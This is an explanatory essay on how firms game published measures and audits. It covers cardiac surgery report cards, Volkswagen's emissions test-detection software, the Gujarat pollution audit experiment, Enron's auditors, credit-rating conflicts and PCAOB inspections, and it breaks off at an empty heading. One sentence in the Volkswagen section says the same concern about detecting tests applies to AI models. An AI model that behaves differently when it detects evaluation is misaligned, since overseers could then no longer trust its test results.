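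Suppose a kettle factory has 100 hours a month for safety work. It can spend them on insulation, which a published test covers, or on lids, which it doesn't cover. The first 50 hours spent on either prevent 10 injuries a year, and the next 50 prevent only 4 more, because the easy improvements come first. The factory splits its time evenly and prevents 20 injuries. Then customers start choosing kettles by their insulation scores, so the factory moves all 100 hours to insulation. Its score rises, and it now prevents 14 insulation injuries instead of 10. But it no longer prevents the 10 lid injuries, so the total falls from 20 to 14, even though the test is accurate and the factory didn't cheat.

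The loss occurs because the hours are fixed. If the factory had added 50 hours for insulation and left the lids alone, it would have prevented 24 injuries. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main results likewise assume that the tasks compete for the same limited attention. A new manager who ran the whole factory more carefully would improve both the lids and the insulation.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when important work is hard to measure, it can be best to pay a fixed wage that ignores the measurable part. They also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers, so that rewarding one task doesn't lead anyone to neglect the other. The fixed wage is an awkward remedy for published tests, because restaurants and factories seem to respond to publicity only when a bad result hurts them, which also gives them a reason to game the test.

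### Choosing easier cases

A hospital can lower its death rate by operating better or by operating on healthier people. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked heart arteries. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons usually know things about a patient that a database doesn't record. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

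Early studies found that fewer bypass patients died after New York introduced its report cards. But these studies counted only people who had the operation, so they could not detect harm to patients whom surgeons turned away. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) instead followed about 1.8 million older Americans who entered hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little choice about whom to admit. The paper compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and used hospital spending on each patient in the previous year as a sign of how ill the patient already was.

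Between 1990 and 1994, this earlier spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, the two states with report cards, and barely changed elsewhere. Among heart attack patients, it rose by 8 to 9% in both groups of states. The patients arriving at hospitals in the report-card states had not become healthier, so surgeons there must have changed whom they operated on.

The table shows the estimated effects on heart attack patients. The "sicker" group, about three in ten patients, had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack. Angioplasty, an alternative to bypass surgery, widens the artery with a small balloon.

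| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients (percentage points) | Sicker patients (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | Up 0.8 to 1.4 | No clear change |
| Had angioplasty | No clear change | Down 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | Down 0.2 | Up about 2 |
| Returned with another heart attack | No clear change | Up about 0.4 |
| Died | No clear change | Up 0.8 in one version of the analysis, no clear change in the other |

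Meanwhile, the one-year death rate among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point, much as the earlier studies had found. Dranove and colleagues attribute this to doctors and hospitals choosing healthier patients. As in the kettle factory, the published measure improved while the sickest patients did worse.

The report cards had some good effects. More of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. The study covers at most the first four years, which is too short for weak surgeons to leave the field or for hospitals to build up their skills. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites a later study by Chen and Meinecke that found both patient selection and better quality when report cards were public.

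Better risk adjustment would reduce the reward for choosing easy patients. Suppose a state knows only which patients have diabetes, and 4% of diabetic patients die after surgery. Surgeons can also see which of them have mild diabetes and which have severe diabetes. Two-thirds have mild diabetes and a 2% risk, while the rest have severe diabetes and an 8% risk. A surgeon of average skill who takes only the mild cases will have half the expected death rate. If the state also records severity, it will expect a rate of 2%, and the surgeon will gain nothing by choosing mild cases. But clinical detail is expensive to collect, and hospitals that supply it have a reason to exaggerate how ill their patients are. Even if the adjustment is right on average, a cautious surgeon may avoid risky patients, because a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation.

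Longer follow-up catches complications that appear after a patient goes home, but it doesn't help if the data leave out people who never had the operation. In New York and Pennsylvania, even the one-year results of bypass patients looked better. Dranove and colleagues therefore suggest reporting on everyone with an illness, whatever treatment they receive. California and Wisconsin had such report cards, and the researchers found no robust evidence of selection there. Heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards. The evidence is thin because it comes from two states whose report cards used less detailed data, but counting every patient removes much of the reward for refusing to operate.

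### Performing for the test

A firm can also make its product behave differently during a test. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car met limits on nitrogen oxides, which harm health. The test ran the car through a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place.

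In a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2017, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realized they could not build a diesel car that would meet strict new emissions limits and attract enough customers. From 2006, its engineers developed software that recognized the published test sequence. The software ran the car's pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. When some engineers objected in late 2006, a supervisor approved the software and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

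Volkswagen's larger diesels used a urea solution to reduce nitrogen oxides in their exhaust. Cheating let the company use less of it on the road, which allowed a smaller tank, more trunk space and longer gaps between services. Buyers could see these benefits, but few had any way to measure the nitrogen oxides.

In 2012 parts began to fail in some of Volkswagen's smaller-engined cars. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained their exhaust systems. They improved the software's test detection by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it on a dynamometer, and later installed the change in existing cars during maintenance. According to an EPA notice quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, the software also used the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When a car can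 detect a test, the results show only how it performs in tests, and the same concern applies to AI models.

The cheating came to light after researchers tested the cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in California with portable equipment. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) found that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. In tests at the California regulator's laboratory, the same two cars had emitted about half the limit or less. The third car exceeded the limit only on hilly rural roads. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) identified the first two cars as Volkswagens.

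The gap found in the road tests did not prove fraud. Hills and traffic affect any car's emissions, and Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Volkswagen exploited this uncertainty for more than a year by giving regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical problems. The regulators asked increasingly specific questions, ran their own tests and threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that the cars controlled emissions differently on a dynamometer than on the road. The regulators' power to stop sales probably did much to force this explanation. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States had the software and that the criminal penalty was $2.8 billion.

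In Europe, the gap between laboratory and road emissions extended well beyond one company. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Clean Mobility* reports that diesel cars passing a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometer emitted an average of 700 to 800 on the road. Government tests of older diesels, approved under the looser "Euro 5" limit, found average road emissions of 4.1 times that limit, according to the ICCT. Engineers can produce such a gap without illegal software by tuning an engine to run cleanly at the speeds and temperatures in the published test and giving less attention to other conditions.

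The Commission had been working on road tests since 2007, according to its Joint Research Centre. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. The road limit was looser, according to ICCT (2016). It was 2.1 times the laboratory limit at first and was due to fall to 1.5 times in January 2020. A 2018 amendment cut the 1.5 to 1.43 and added road tests of cars already in use, according to AECC's *Real Driving Emissions*.

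Another reform allowed the Commission to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. Legalblog.ie's *Surveillance Vehicles* adds that, from September 2020, manufacturers had to open their software protocols to outside checks. The Joint Research Centre reports that cars approved with the road test emit substantially less nitrogen oxide than earlier ones. The road test may not explain the whole drop, because regulators improved the laboratory test at the same time and the scandal put manufacturers under closer scrutiny.

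### Polishing self-reported figures

Gaming is easier still when a firm supplies its own results. The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars on a website where families can compare them. One part of the rating comes from inspectors who visit the homes. Another comes from quality measures, such as how many residents have bedsores or serious falls, and many of these rely on assessments by the home's own staff. The third part, staffing, also relied on the homes' own reports until the government switched to payroll records, which an auditor can check.

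The overall rating starts with the inspection result, and good scores on the other parts can raise it. A nursing home that inspectors gave three stars could therefore gain a star without improving its care, by leaving falls and bedsores out of its records.

One way to look for this is to compare the homes' own figures with the inspectors' findings. If reported bedsores halve over five years while inspectors find as many problems as before, the records may have improved more than the care. But the comparison is imperfect, because inspectors also count problems unrelated to bedsores, such as dirty kitchens.

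A stronger check is to measure the same thing twice. Suppose a home reports bedsores in 2% of its residents, and an inspector examines 20 residents at random and finds sores on four. If the home's figure were right, an inspector would find four or more less than once in 1,000 such checks. The home might still be honest if its staff define a bedsore differently or if several residents have got worse since their last assessment.

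### Countermeasures and their costs

Unannounced inspections make it harder for a firm to comply only while the inspector is there. Suppose a safety rule costs a factory $1,000 a week to follow. If inspectors visit once a year and announce the date, the factory can follow the rule for that week alone and save $51,000. If they arrive unannounced, they will catch a factory that never follows the rule, but the fine has to exceed $52,000 to make compliance cheaper. Surprise visits waste time when a machine they need to see is off or the right people are away, and inspectors need a legal right to enter without notice.

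Random sampling stops a firm from submitting only its best work. According to TransportPolicy.net's *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, the EPA has retested about 15% of the groups into which it sorts new cars, and picked two-thirds of those at random. But it ran these tests in its own laboratory, where a Volkswagen would probably have detected the test sequence and passed. Sampling also requires many tests when faults are rare. If one unit in 1,000 is faulty, an inspector has to test about 3,000 units for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty unit.

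Tests under real conditions catch products that do well only in a laboratory, but the results are less precise, so regulators have to allow a margin for error. Europe's first road limit let a car emit 168 milligrams per kilometer, although the laboratory limit was 80. Better instruments can reduce the margin. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility* reports that a review of more than 550 tests concluded the margin could fall from 43% to 23%.

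A regulator can also keep a measure secret until the test, much as OSHA kept its cutoff for press releases secret. Firms then can't aim at the measure, but honest ones can't check in advance that they will pass, and they may challenge a bad result as arbitrary. A secret measure can also leak. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. As a compromise, a regulator testing cars could publish the range of speeds, hills and temperatures that a test may include, then pick the exact route at random on the day. Results would be harder to compare, because some cars would get an easier route than others.

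Outcome data are harder for a firm to make look better when someone else gathers them. Dranove and colleagues took deaths from government records and used insurance claims to find patients who returned to any hospital, including hospitals that had not treated them before. Such data can take years to arrive, require access to private records, and reflect many things that a firm doesn't control. The people who collect the data must also have no reason to please the firm, since auditors hired by polluting factories have reported false readings.

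## Does it matter who pays the auditor?

An audit protects investors only if the auditor finds a problem and reports it. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo (1981) defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor does both. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this definition as one of the two most cited. If an auditor finds 80% of serious errors and reports 90% of those, the quality is 72%. Finding errors takes skill and effort, but an auditor who reports them can lose the client.

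### When silence pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a client has hidden a large loss. The client earns the audit firm $2 million a year in profit and would stay for ten more years, but it will leave if the auditor reports the loss. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those ten years of profit are worth about $12.3 million today. If the auditor keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that someone else discovers the loss, which would cost the audit firm $50 million in penalties and lost business from other clients. The expected cost of silence is $5 million, so a firm that cares only about money will keep quiet.

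The table shows how the decision changes when one of these assumptions does.

| Change | Expected loss from reporting | Expected cost of silence | Better for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.3 million | $5 million | Silence |
| The chance of exposure rises to 25% | $12.3 million | $12.5 million | Reporting |
| Exposure would cost $125 million | $12.3 million | $12.5 million | Reporting |
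| The client must change auditors in two years anyway | $3.5 million | $5 million | Reporting |
| An honest report has only a 30% chance of losing the client | $3.7 million | $5 million | Reporting |
| The client also buys consulting worth $2 million a year in profit | $24.6 million | $5 million | Silence |

DeAngelo argued that large audit firms have more reason to be honest because they have more clients to lose if they are caught being dishonest. This assumes that clients want an honest auditor. If they prefer a lenient one, a reputation for keeping quiet about problems can bring in business.

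### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

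Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned these plants an auditor at random and paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

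In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these "back-checks". The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results showed widespread false reporting of particles in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors had reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. In the back-checks, 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

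A reading just below the limit lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors invented readings rather than just slightly lowering the bad ones.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from a better choice of auditors. But it was incomplete, because 39% of the smoke readings in audits under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

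About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old rules influenced it heavily. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

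The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because only the worst polluters reduced their pollution. The others probably didn't because the regulator rarely took harsh action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over, so a mildly polluting plant had little to fear from an accurate report.

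The experiment cannot show how much the source of the money mattered by itself, because every plant under the new rules got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together. There is some separate evidence on the accuracy bonus. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, at the start of the second year. But the researchers did not randomize the bonus, so something else that changed at that time could have contributed.

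Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the back-checks, since an auditor could have pocketed the extra money. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. These figures cover only two years, and the engineers who do the back-checks could eventually collude with auditors too.

### Andersen and Enron

In February 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which both audited the energy company Enron and sold it consulting, met to discuss whether to keep it as a client. A primary consideration in the decision to stay was that fees could reach $100 million, according to an internal email reported by CNN Money (2002). At the meeting, Andersen also discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who was earning money from a partnership involved in Enron's off-the-books deals. Fox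 News (2015) reports that Andersen thought it could manage the risks.

In October 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts it would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in December. Andersen fired its lead auditor on the account, David Duncan, saying he had organized the disposal of Enron documents after regulators asked for information. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

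CFO reports that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, conceded that $100 million a year was a lot of money but denied that it had made the auditors less vigilant. The firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron as a client. But an individual partner can face very different incentives. If half of a partner's pay depends on one client, losing that client is a serious personal loss even if it hardly affects the firm.

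Consulting adds to the pressure a client can put on its auditor, because the client can quietly cancel a consulting contract to punish the auditor, whereas dismissing the auditor may alarm investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

The email shows that Andersen considered the fees when it decided to keep the client, but it doesn't show that the fees caused its auditors to overlook anything. Evidence from other companies suggests that auditors' concern for their reputation often outweighs the influence of fees. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among companies in financial trouble, auditors were more likely to issue a going-concern warning if the client was large. If fees were the main influence, large clients should have received fewer warnings. Auditors may be more careful with large clients because a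 large failure attracts more lawsuits and publicity.

Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) also find in *The State of Audit Quality* that audit opinions are highly accurate even though clients pay for them. They estimate that the market value lost when companies disclose material errors is only about 0.025% of the market's average value per year. But such figures include only errors that someone discovers, so Enron's audits would have counted as accurate for most of 2001.

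### Who pays for bond ratings?

Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, originally charged the investors who used the ratings. In the early 1970s they began charging the borrowers who issue the bonds. Cheap photocopying was spreading at the time, which made it easier for investors to share ratings without paying.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

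S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest. They rose only for bonds that probably earned S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating.

A higher rating can still be accurate, because an issuer that pays may also give the agency private information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, relative to agencies that still charged investors. This seriously challenges the view that issuer payment made ratings worse, since the main purpose of a rating is to predict defaults. The change in 1974 shows that who pays can affect the result, but not that S&P's earlier, lower ratings were more accurate.

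Competition could make the conflict of interest worse. Suppose the auditor with the $12.3 million client has few rivals, so it has only a 30% chance of losing the client if it reports honestly. Reporting then has an expected cost of $3.7 million and is the better choice. If new rivals raise that chance to 80%, the expected cost rises to $9.8 million and staying silent becomes the better choice. Competition can also reduce the future profits from a good reputation, so the auditor has less to lose if someone exposes it.

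*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of a third rating agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. In industries where its share grew more, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded.

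S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies with "speculative" (low) ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with "investment grade" (high) ratings. When Fitch's share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition reduced the rewards of a good reputation. Shopping by issuers for the best rating is a less likely cause, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays.

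Researchers disagree about whether competition raised ratings. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) adjusted for hidden differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. That finding does not by itself explain why the ratings predicted defaults less well.

The effect of competition may also depend on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, another agency, gained share.

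Reputation is a weak restraint on rating agencies partly because mistakes take so long to appear. An agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before the borrower has to repay it. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, and cite evidence that competition improves analysts' work.

### Factory audits for global brands

Many international brands require audits of working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 of these audits, which one company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5.

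The study compared audits of the same factory, so fixed differences between factories cannot explain the gap. Who paid was not randomly assigned, though interviews suggested that the brands usually made this decision and did not base it on the factory's record. The study also had no back-checks to show how many violations the auditors missed.

The effect looks small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. It may be small because the brands, which had reason to want to know about problems, nearly always decided which factories to audit, even when the factory paid. The power to choose or dismiss an auditor may matter more than who pays.

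Other features of the audit had effects of a similar size. Auditors reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before, perhaps because that person had become friendly with its managers or looked for the same problems as last time. Teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, and better-trained teams also reported more. A brand that wants a more thorough audit could therefore pay the bill itself and also ask who is on the team.

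### A reason to let sellers pay

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) shows that certificates can inform buyers better when sellers pay for them, because buyers can also learn from a seller's decision to be checked. The market loses that information if buyers pay for the checks.

Suppose half the sellers in a market offer goods worth $100 to buyers that cost $70 to make. The other half offer goods worth $20 that cost nothing to make. Buyers who can't tell the goods apart will pay no more than the average value, $60, so the sellers of the better goods stay out. If an honest certifier charges sellers $25, every seller of the better goods will buy a certificate, sell for $100 and make a profit of $5. Sellers of the worse goods won't apply, so buyers can identify their goods without anyone testing them.

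Now suppose that only buyers can order a check, which costs them $7, and that good sellers charge $90. Every poor seller would charge $90 too if buyers never checked, but none would if buyers always did, and then the checks would be a waste of money. The market therefore settles where about one in nine poor sellers asks for $90 and buyers check 78% of the goods offered at that price. Buyers who don't check have a 10% chance of paying $90 for something worth $20.

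A certifier that charges buyers also profits from their uncertainty, since buyers who are confident won't pay for a check. In Stahl and Strausz's model, the certifier sets a fee that keeps the market as opaque as possible. Having buyers pay can still be better for society if a subsidy brings the price of a check below its cost.

Stahl and Strausz's model assumes that the certifier always tells the truth, so it does not address the concern that auditors may keep quiet to please a client. They acknowledge this concern, but point out that a seller with a low-quality product has a reason to bribe the certifier no matter who pays the official fee. Their argument supports letting sellers decide whether to be audited, but gives much less support to letting them choose the auditor.

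### Other ways to pay for an audit

Each alternative to the auditee-pays model weakens one bad incentive but creates a new problem.

| Arrangement | Incentive it fixes | Problem it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Firms pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors | The auditor's fee no longer depends on a favorable report | Whoever runs the fund must set the right fee, and a low one encourages careless work |
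| Someone assigns auditors at random | Firms can't shop for a lenient auditor | The auditor may not know the industry, and good work wins no extra clients |
| An insurer pays | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a danger it has insured | The insurer has little reason to look for harm outside the policy, or to publish the results |
| Investors pay | People deciding whether to buy want to hear bad news | Others can use the results without paying, and investors who already own the asset may want good news |
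| The government pays | The payer can act for bystanders as well as customers | Politicians can cut the budget or put pressure on the auditor |
| Firms must change auditors regularly | The auditor has less future income from the client to protect | Each new auditor has to learn the business from the start |

Investors who pay for a credit rating may have a stake in the result. A fund that holds a company's bonds may lose money if the rating falls, while one that has bet against the company may gain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that such interests can bias these ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company's own investors were more sophisticated, presumably because those investors were more likely to notice it.

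A publicly funded auditor can still be fooled. Stiftung Warentest, a German product tester that receives a state subsidy, used to order products directly from their makers. According to Stahl and Strausz, it found that makers were tampering with the test products, and it now buys products in shops like any other customer.

False reports were common in Gujarat even though plants had to change auditors after three years. An auditor who expects to lose a client soon still has a reason to be lenient if the next client is looking for leniency. Mandatory rotation should work better if firms can't choose the next auditor.

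Several of the other remedies also depend on each other. Paying auditors from a central fund doesn't stop firms from choosing the most lenient one, and an auditor assigned at random may still take a bribe. Financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that random assignments in such fields last longer than a year.

One combination would let each firm decide whether to be audited. Firms that volunteered would pay a standard fee into a fund, which would assign each of them an auditor for a fixed term, say five years. The firm could not dismiss the auditor during that term. Buyers would still learn something from a firm's decision to volunteer. In the example of the hidden loss, the auditor would lose no income by reporting it, so even a small risk of exposure would make honesty the better choice. But the auditor would earn the same fee for doing little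 work and finding nothing, so the fund would have to repeat some of the checks itself.

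## Who checks the auditors?

Investors can't tell from an auditor's opinion how thorough the audit was. A careless audit of honest accounts produces the same clean opinion as a careful one, so an audit is itself a credence good. In Gujarat, engineers exposed false reports by repeating some of the auditors' readings. In American finance, a national inspector does a similar job, while industry relies on a chain of organizations that assess one another.

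### The accounting board

American audit firms used to review each other's work. After accounting scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. The SEC appoints its five members, approves its budget and can overturn its penalties. Listed companies and brokers can't choose the inspectors but must fund them through a fee, which came to $306 million for 2026 according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026).

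The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors read parts of the auditors' files for 64 of KPMG's audits, 48 picked because they looked risky, 12 at random and four to study particular topics. In eight of the 64, they found that KPMG had signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB calls this a "Part I.A deficiency", and the share of inspected audits that have one is the usual measure of a firm's performance.

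A deficiency in an audit doesn't mean that the client's accounts were wrong. The inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they have no direct access to the client's managers or books. None of the eight cases at KPMG had led the client to restate its accounts by the time of the PCAOB's report.

All eight of KPMG's deficient audits were among the 48 risky ones. None of the 12 random ones was deficient, but this offers limited reassurance, because if one in ten of KPMG's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would still contain none 28% of the time.

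The public sees only part of each report. Part I describes the faults in individual audits but identifies each client only by a label such as "Issuer A", so shareholders can't tell whether their own company's audit was one of them. Part II criticizes the firm's quality control, the system it uses to keep its audits up to standard. By law, Part II stays private if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. On September 1, 2026, the PCAOB (2026) published further portions of two older reports because the problems had not been fixed in time. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix problems, but a company choosing an auditor in the meantime may not know the problems exist.

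The PCAOB can fine audit firms, bar individual auditors and cancel a firm's registration, which stops it from auditing American public companies. Its largest fine, $25 million in 2024, was against KPMG's Dutch firm for widespread cheating on internal training exams. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* explains that disciplinary cases stay secret until they are settled or final. Investors may therefore rely on a firm for years without knowing that it is fighting serious charges.

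Auditors can game inspections too. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then reviewed the files for some of those audits. The lists showed KPMG which work would be checked, much as Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over this and over cheating on training exams.

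### Do inspections improve audits?

Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, wherever that auditor is based. For years, some governments, including China's, refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, which gave researchers a useful comparison between auditors the inspectors could visit and those they could not.

Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared the two groups before and after inspections began. They had not differed noticeably before then. Suppose auditors in both groups had given going-concern warnings to 4% of their clients. If the rate later rose to 7% where inspectors had access and 5% where they did not, the estimated effect of access would be two percentage points, because the rate would probably have risen by one point anyway. Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection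 gave more of these warnings and reported more material weaknesses in internal controls, and that their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

Nervous auditors may have issued more warnings just to protect themselves, but that wouldn't explain why their clients seemed to manipulate profits less. A harder problem is that the countries that kept inspectors out may have differed from the others in ways that changed over the same years.

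In *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, Nemit Shroff (2020) examined whether investors cared about inspections of auditors. Shroff compared foreign auditors' clients before and after the PCAOB inspected those auditors, with clients of uninspected auditors as the control group. Companies whose auditors were inspected went on to raise more outside finance and invest more. This fits the British evidence that credible accounts make borrowing easier, and in this study the companies had not chosen the extra scrutiny.

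Inspected auditors can gain as well. Aobdia and Shroff (2017) found that the market share of inspected foreign auditors rose by 4 to 6% after the PCAOB published its reports on them. Inspections may also drive out bad auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that left the American public-company market after Sarbanes-Oxley. Those firms had been worse than the ones that stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more willing to give going-concern warnings.

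Together, these studies make a good case that inspection improved auditing in its early years. They can't show whether inspectors are as demanding today.

### Why did deficiency rates fall?

The latest reports on the six largest American firms came out in August 2026. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency in each year.

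| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% to 8% in a year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is skeptical of the results in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If the trend since 2022 had merely continued, the Big Four's rate would have been about 17%. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to drop findings. Firms see a draft and have 30 days to object to the board, and can later ask the SEC for a review. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but this time the reports on Deloitte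 and KPMG are dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY. Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps any such challenge secret.

Other evidence makes favoritism toward the Big Four less likely. Rates also fell at firms with little political influence. Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* that the rate dropped from 53% to 32% among American firms that have 100 or fewer listed clients and don't belong to a global network. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), the PCAOB's acting chair said in September 2025, months before Logothetis took office, that early results for the six largest firms were already better. The Big Four's rate had also been only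 12% in 2020, so 8% is low but not extraordinary.

Inspectors could instead have become gentler with everyone. We would then expect the rate to fall among the foreign members of the global networks too, but it rose from 24% to 26%. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators elsewhere also found more problems. American audits may have improved more than others, or foreign regulators may have stayed strict while American ones relaxed.

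Kramer calculates odds of 1 in 14,000 that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement. But the calculation treats the inspected audits as random samples, and the PCAOB chooses most of them based on risk. It also warns in its reports that results aren't necessarily comparable between years or firms. I suspect audits did improve, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The PCAOB could test this by having experienced inspectors grade a mixture of files from 2023 and 2025 by the same standard, with the dates removed as far as possible.

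### A regulator under pressure

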